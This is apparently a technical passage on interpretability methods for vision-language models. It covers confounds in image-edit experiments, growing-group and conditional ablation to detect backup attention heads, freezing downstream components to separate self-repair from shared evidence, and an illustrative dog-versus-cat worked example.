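An edit can change more than the researcher intended. In 46 of the 60 safety pairs, the editing tool also changed pixels outside the marked region. A region score below 1 may therefore reflect these stray changes as well as spreading in the encoder. Reporting the other 14 pairs separately would help distinguish the two, though few may remain after excluding pairs in which the model misclassifies either picture. Wang and colleagues inspected their edited photographs by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the target.

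Changing only the hue avoids most unintended differences between the images but produces objects that rarely exist. A model may have seen many yellow bananas in training and almost no blue ones, so a blue banana conflicts unusually strongly with what it learned. If this conflict changes how much the model relies on the picture and on memory, the result won't apply to an ordinary photograph in which the two agree. Pairs of real photographs with equally plausible answers, such as a red and a green apple, would reduce this problem, but they also differ in shape, lighting and background.

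Some wrong answers don't reflect how much a model relies on the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that errors on "this" questions about colour were typically disagreements over shades, such as gold or orange. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat their size results with caution. When they asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the models' results agreed with the original ones only about half the time. The researchers suspect that the models partly respond to keywords rather than comparing the objects.

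A control edit can help separate the effect of the evidence from that of the editing. Researchers could use the same tool to recolour a plate next to the banana, then ask about the banana's colour again. If the answer changes, the edit has affected it without changing the banana. For patching, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* includes two further checks. The first replaces a state with itself, which should change nothing, and it produced exactly zero change at every layer. The second takes the replacement state from an unrelated image with the same prompt, topic and object counts, which helps show whether an effect depends on the edited picture or on those shared properties.

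## Finding backups with joint and conditional ablation

Suppose swapping the dog in a photograph for a cat reverses a vision-language model's answer, but disabling three attention heads that attend to the dog hardly changes it. The three heads may be irrelevant, other heads may hold the same evidence, or other heads may compensate once the three are disabled. Researchers can narrow this down by ablating progressively larger groups, by testing which components matter more after an ablation, and by stopping later components from responding to it. They have used the first method on several vision-language models, but published uses of the other two appear to cover only text-only models, so the versions described here for visual tokens and routes are proposals.

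### Ablating growing groups

This procedure needs a question, a pair of images with different answers to it, a list of carriers of one kind (tokens, heads or routes) and a continuous metric such as the logit difference. The researcher ranks the carriers, ablates the top few, then adds more until the damage levels off. The result is a curve of damage against group size, which the researcher compares with the effect of changing the whole image on the same question and metric. The share accounted for by a group S is

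share(S) = D(S) / D(image)

A share of 0.04 means that ablating S does 4% as much damage as changing the whole image. It doesn't mean that S carries 4% of the evidence. To see the difference, let R be everything else that carries the image, and ablate R while leaving S intact. What S can supply alone is

supply(S) = 1 − D(R) / D(image)

If S and R make separate contributions, the share and the supply are equal. Otherwise they differ by the interaction between S and R, divided by D(image). For either of two redundant tokens, the share is 0 and the supply is 1, while if the model needs both tokens, the share is 1 and the supply is 0. When interactions are strong, no single fraction describes the group, and researchers should report both numbers, as Kim and colleagues did in effect for attention heads.

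The share can also exceed 1, as it would for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small whose ablation did more damage than ablating all 144.

A flat curve doesn't always mean that the damage has levelled off, because interchangeable copies can keep it flat until the last one is ablated. The researcher should therefore continue until the group includes every carrier of its kind. For visual tokens, the researcher can also check the final value. Replacing every visual token before the first layer with those from the cat photograph is the same as showing the model that photograph, so the share must be exactly 1. If the curve for another kind of carrier ends well below 1, the rest of the evidence takes a route outside the group.

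The shape of the curve depends on the ranking, and single-ablation effects rank carriers poorly when the carriers share evidence. When Kim and colleagues ranked heads by contributions estimated from many subsets, they needed fewer heads to restore or remove most of the answer's logit than when they ranked them by single-ablation effects or attention. They ranked LLaVA's visual tokens the same way and found that only some of the tokens on the main object contributed, along with a few in the background.

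*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the heads of four VLMs as "pointers" and as "writers", and only 35 to 47 heads are in the top 100 of both lists. The top pointer ranks between 33rd and 55th as a writer. The paper ablates 5 to 30 heads at a time and compares each group with the same number of randomly chosen heads.

Such a control shows whether the damage comes from the chosen heads or from ablating so many. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing even a large fraction of the heads impaired object localisation only slightly when their analysis had rated those heads unimportant. But removing the heads most important for classifying objects severely impaired localisation, although the two tasks shared few important heads. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the removed heads specialise in the task being tested.

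Accuracy is a poor metric for these curves. When Shanbhag and colleagues removed heads, accuracy on questions rose at first and had returned to its starting level once 20 were removed, so the share computed from accuracy would have been negative for the smaller groups and zero for the group of 20.

The test takes *g*(1 + *r*) + 2 forward passes per question, where *g* is the number of group sizes and *r* is the number of random controls for each size. This total includes one pass for each intact image. With eight sizes and ten controls for each, the test takes 90 passes per question.

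### Conditional co-ablation

A growing group can show that several components share the work without showing which ones replace which. Conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set S that the researcher already suspects of carrying the evidence. It measures how much the effect of ablating another component *u* grows once S is gone. Let z(M) be the model's logits after ablating a set M, and z the intact logits. The score that Gong and colleagues define is

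growth(u | S) = E[z(S) − z(S ∪ u)] − E[z − z(u)]

E measures the size of a change *v* in the logits, averaged over prompts:

E[v] = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)², summed over all words i in the vocabulary

where p is the intact model's output distribution and v̄ is the average of v weighted by p. The score needs no right answer, because it counts any change in the output. It takes two passes for each candidate and two shared ones, so testing the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 passes per prompt.

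The method subtracts a candidate's effect in the intact model because the candidate can be important for reasons unrelated to S. If ablating it does the same damage whether or not S is ablated, the change in its effect is zero. In terms of the interactions defined earlier, this change is the sum of all interactions between the candidate and one or more members of S. The method obtains this sum without measuring each interaction separately.

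The proof that scores from the intact model can miss a backup uses a small invented network. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. The network's support for the right answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

where *b* is the backup's activation. A second component, *n*, has no influence on the output. Both *b* and *n* are 1 in the intact network. As long as *q* is 1, the support is 1 whatever *b* does, so ablating *b* has no effect and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The same is true of *n*, so intact-model scores for single components rate them equally. Once *q* is 0, ablating *b* lowers the support from 1 to 0, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

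Gong and colleagues tested whether the score could find the eight documented backups for GPT-2 small's three name movers. They report the ROC-AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
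| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth with other primary sets, matched in damage | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the output change. Ablating these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are ablated, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Even with the right primary set, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups.

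They also tested whether the selected heads fill a gap in the known circuit. They kept only the circuit active, removed the name movers, and compared the damage with that from the same removal in the full model. Without the backups, the damage differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads whose effect grew most after the removal cut the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads raised it slightly, to 0.50. This test alone doesn't identify backups, because the difference fell further, to 0.18, when heads were ranked only by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model.

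The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so intact-model scores that compare components can still help find backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their activity in the intact model followed that of the name movers, which gave an ROC-AUC of 0.93. But removing the top eight heads in this ranking reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less closely than removing heads chosen by the growth score did, so the growth score still adds information.

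Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across four types of primary set, the correlation between a head's growth and the repair it provided averaged 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 tests. Growth therefore contains some information about repair but is a poor guide to individual heads.

A high score also doesn't prove that a component was dormant. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe would also show growth, yet they are active in the intact model even when their net effect is close to zero. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases fit a proportional response better than an abrupt switch.

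### Candidates for backup in a vision-language model

For VLMs, the primary set could be tokens, heads or a route. The table lists the number of forward passes per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 576 visual tokens and 1,024 attention heads.

| Primary set | Candidates | Passes | Control primary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 tokens on a small object | Two surrounding rings, high-norm tokens, 57 blocks of nine other tokens | 122 | A block of the same shape elsewhere |
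| 20 heads that carry image evidence | The other 1,004 heads | 2,010 | 20 heads matched in damage and depth |
| Attention from the last position to the image | Question tokens, role markers, words of the reply so far | 8 | The same route, with states from another photograph of a dog |

Testing tokens in blocks avoids the tiny effects that Yang and colleagues found for single tokens. The row for tokens would also include a test of the ring alone, which is missing from Neo and colleagues' experiment.

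When there are several backups, the test can miss them all. If the ring and the high-norm tokens both hold "dog", removing the object and then either group leaves the other, so the effect of removing each group doesn't grow. A researcher can check for this by adding the ring to the primary set and repeating the test. The single effects from the intact model remain valid, so a second round needs only one new pass per remaining candidate and one shared pass. Adding the wrong components makes the test less accurate, so it is safer to start with a small primary set than a large, doubtful one. In GPT-2 small, a primary set of one name mover found the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.94, while a set of all three name movers and four unrelated heads scored 0.74.

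The measure E also has two problems. With two possible answers, it equals P(1 − P) times the squared change in the logit difference, where P is the intact probability of one answer. For the same change, a question that the model answers with 99% confidence therefore gets about 1/25 the weight of one it answers with 50% confidence, so averages over many questions will mostly reflect the uncertain ones. Squaring also removes the sign, so a head that pushes harder against the right answer after the ablation can rank as high as a backup. Researchers who know the competing answers can avoid both problems by using the logit difference directly.

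### Freezing downstream components

Growth can occur because a component responds to the loss, or because it held the same evidence all along. To distinguish the two, a researcher records a component's output in the intact run, then ablates the primary set S while holding that component, X, at the recorded output. If m is the logit difference, the part of it that X's response protects is

L(X) = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, X frozen)

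A positive L means that the response helped the right answer. If X contributes the same amount with and without S, L is zero even if X and S hold the same evidence. McGrath and colleagues define a component's direct effect as the effect of ablating it while every other component is frozen.

This connects the method to conditional co-ablation. When both use the logit difference, it follows from the definitions that

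growth(X | S) = L(X) + overlap(X, S)

The overlap is the extra damage from ablating X when S is gone rather than present, starting from X's intact output in both cases. In GPT-2 small, the damage is 0.28 from removing the name movers, 0.30 from removing the eight backups, and 1.30 from removing both, so removing the backups does 0.72 more damage when the name movers are gone. The backups' response accounts for 0.57 of this, the loss that Gong and colleagues measured when they froze the backups. The remaining 0.15 is the overlap, which could be measurement error. The split is approximate because they froze the backups only at the last position, and the ablations may have covered more positions.

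A positive L can still mean two different things, as a simplified model by McGrath and colleagues illustrates. The output is the sum of a component *x* and a later component *f* that responds to it. With a signal of 10:

| Type of response | Intact (x + f) | x ablated | x ablated, f frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Erasure | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

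Freezing *f* lowers the output by 10 in both cases, but the intact output includes the evidence only under self-repair. The researcher has to look at *f*'s contribution in the intact run to tell the two cases apart.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used freezing on the Mary and John task in six sizes of Pythia, a family of text-only models. In each model, they disabled enough name-copying heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They chose the backup heads on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones. In some runs they also froze two suppressor heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. The last three columns show how far the correct name's lead fell.

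| Parameters | Contribution removed | Ordinary ablation | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ordinary ablation slightly increased the lead, so the disabled heads would seem useless. When both the backups and the suppressors were frozen, the lead fell by about as much as the disabled heads had contributed. Most of this model's repair came from the suppressors, which had less to suppress after the ablation. In the largest model, freezing the backups reduced the lead by a further 0.30, although the direct contributions of all the remaining heads outside the suppressors had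 risen by only 0.07 in total. Adding up those changes would have understated the backups' role.

The loss in a frozen run also doesn't measure the "true" importance of the disabled heads. In the three largest models, the loss exceeded the contribution removed because the rest of the network still responded, and some of those responses increased the loss. Gupta and colleagues also froze heads that had hardly responded, to check whether freezing itself does damage. As another control, they replaced intact outputs with themselves, which should change nothing.

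Freezing causes an extra problem in a VLM, because a frozen component keeps supplying the evidence it received in the intact run. If a researcher ablates the dog's visual tokens and freezes the question tokens, the question tokens still encode "dog" and may restore the answer. If they do, L is negative, which shows that the question tokens normally pass on the evidence but doesn't measure backup. A researcher can avoid this by freezing only a head's attention weights and letting the head mix the values from the damaged run. Freezing the weights stops the head from shifting attention to surviving tokens but doesn't restore the lost evidence. Each freezing test takes one pass to record the intact run, one for the ordinary ablation and one for each frozen group or control.

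### A worked analysis of one question

The numbers here are illustrative. A LLaVA-type model with 1,024 attention heads receives a photograph of a dog on a bed and the question "What is on the bed?" Its reply begins "It is a", and "dog" leads "cat" by 5.0 logits as the next token. A researcher picks the three heads that attend most to the dog. At the last position, the researcher replaces the part of each head's output that comes from the visual tokens with the same part from a run on the cat version of the photograph. The lead falls only to 4.6 and the answer stays "dog", so the model at first appears to hardly use the image.

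The researcher then shows the model the whole cat photograph, which changes the lead to −5.0, a drop of 10. The three heads therefore account for 4% of the effect. The researcher next tests larger groups of heads, then replaces the states at the text positions in every layer with those from the cat run.

| Replaced with values from the cat run | Lead of "dog" | Damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4% |
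| 20 heads | 0.9 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 100 heads | −0.9 | 5.9 | 59% |
| All 1,024 heads (the direct route) | −1.0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Text positions before the last | 3.5 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Direct route and text positions | −5.0 | 10.0 | 100% |

The curve for the heads levels off at 60%, so the image must also reach the answer through the text positions. Replacing only the text positions does 15% of the damage, which brings the total for the two routes to 75%. The remaining 25% is the interaction between the routes, which means that they carry some of the same evidence. Alone, the direct route can supply 85% and the text positions 40%, more than their shares of 60% and 15%. The bottom row must show 100%, because the last position then receives information only from the cat run, and any other value would mean there is a mistake in the code.

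To find out why the three heads seemed so unimportant, the researcher tests the other 1,021 with conditional co-ablation, which takes 2,044 passes per pair of photographs. The researcher uses 16 other dog-and-cat pairs to choose the heads, so that chance effects in the original photograph don't decide the result. This takes 32,704 passes in total and identifies eight heads. In the original photograph, replacing the image evidence in these eight heads causes 0.3 of damage when the three heads are intact, while replacing it in all eleven causes 3.3. Subtracting the damage from each group alone gives a growth of 3.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.6, compared with 0.1 for eight random heads.

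Finally, the researcher replaces the evidence in the three heads again, but freezes what the eight heads take from the image at its intact value. The lead falls to 2.6, compared with 4.6 when the eight could respond, so their response had preserved 2.0 logits. The other 0.6 of the growth is overlap that doesn't depend on a response. Freezing eight other heads that showed little growth changes the lead by less than 0.1. After every replacement, the model still gives the right colour for the curtains, which are the same in both photographs.

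The corrected conclusion is that the model's choice between "dog" and "cat" depends on the image, and that the first effect was small mostly because eight other heads repaired the loss. This conclusion depends on the whole-image test. If showing the cat photograph had lowered the lead by only 0.5, the three heads' 0.4 would have been most of the effect, and the researcher would have been right to conclude that the model hardly used the picture to choose between them.
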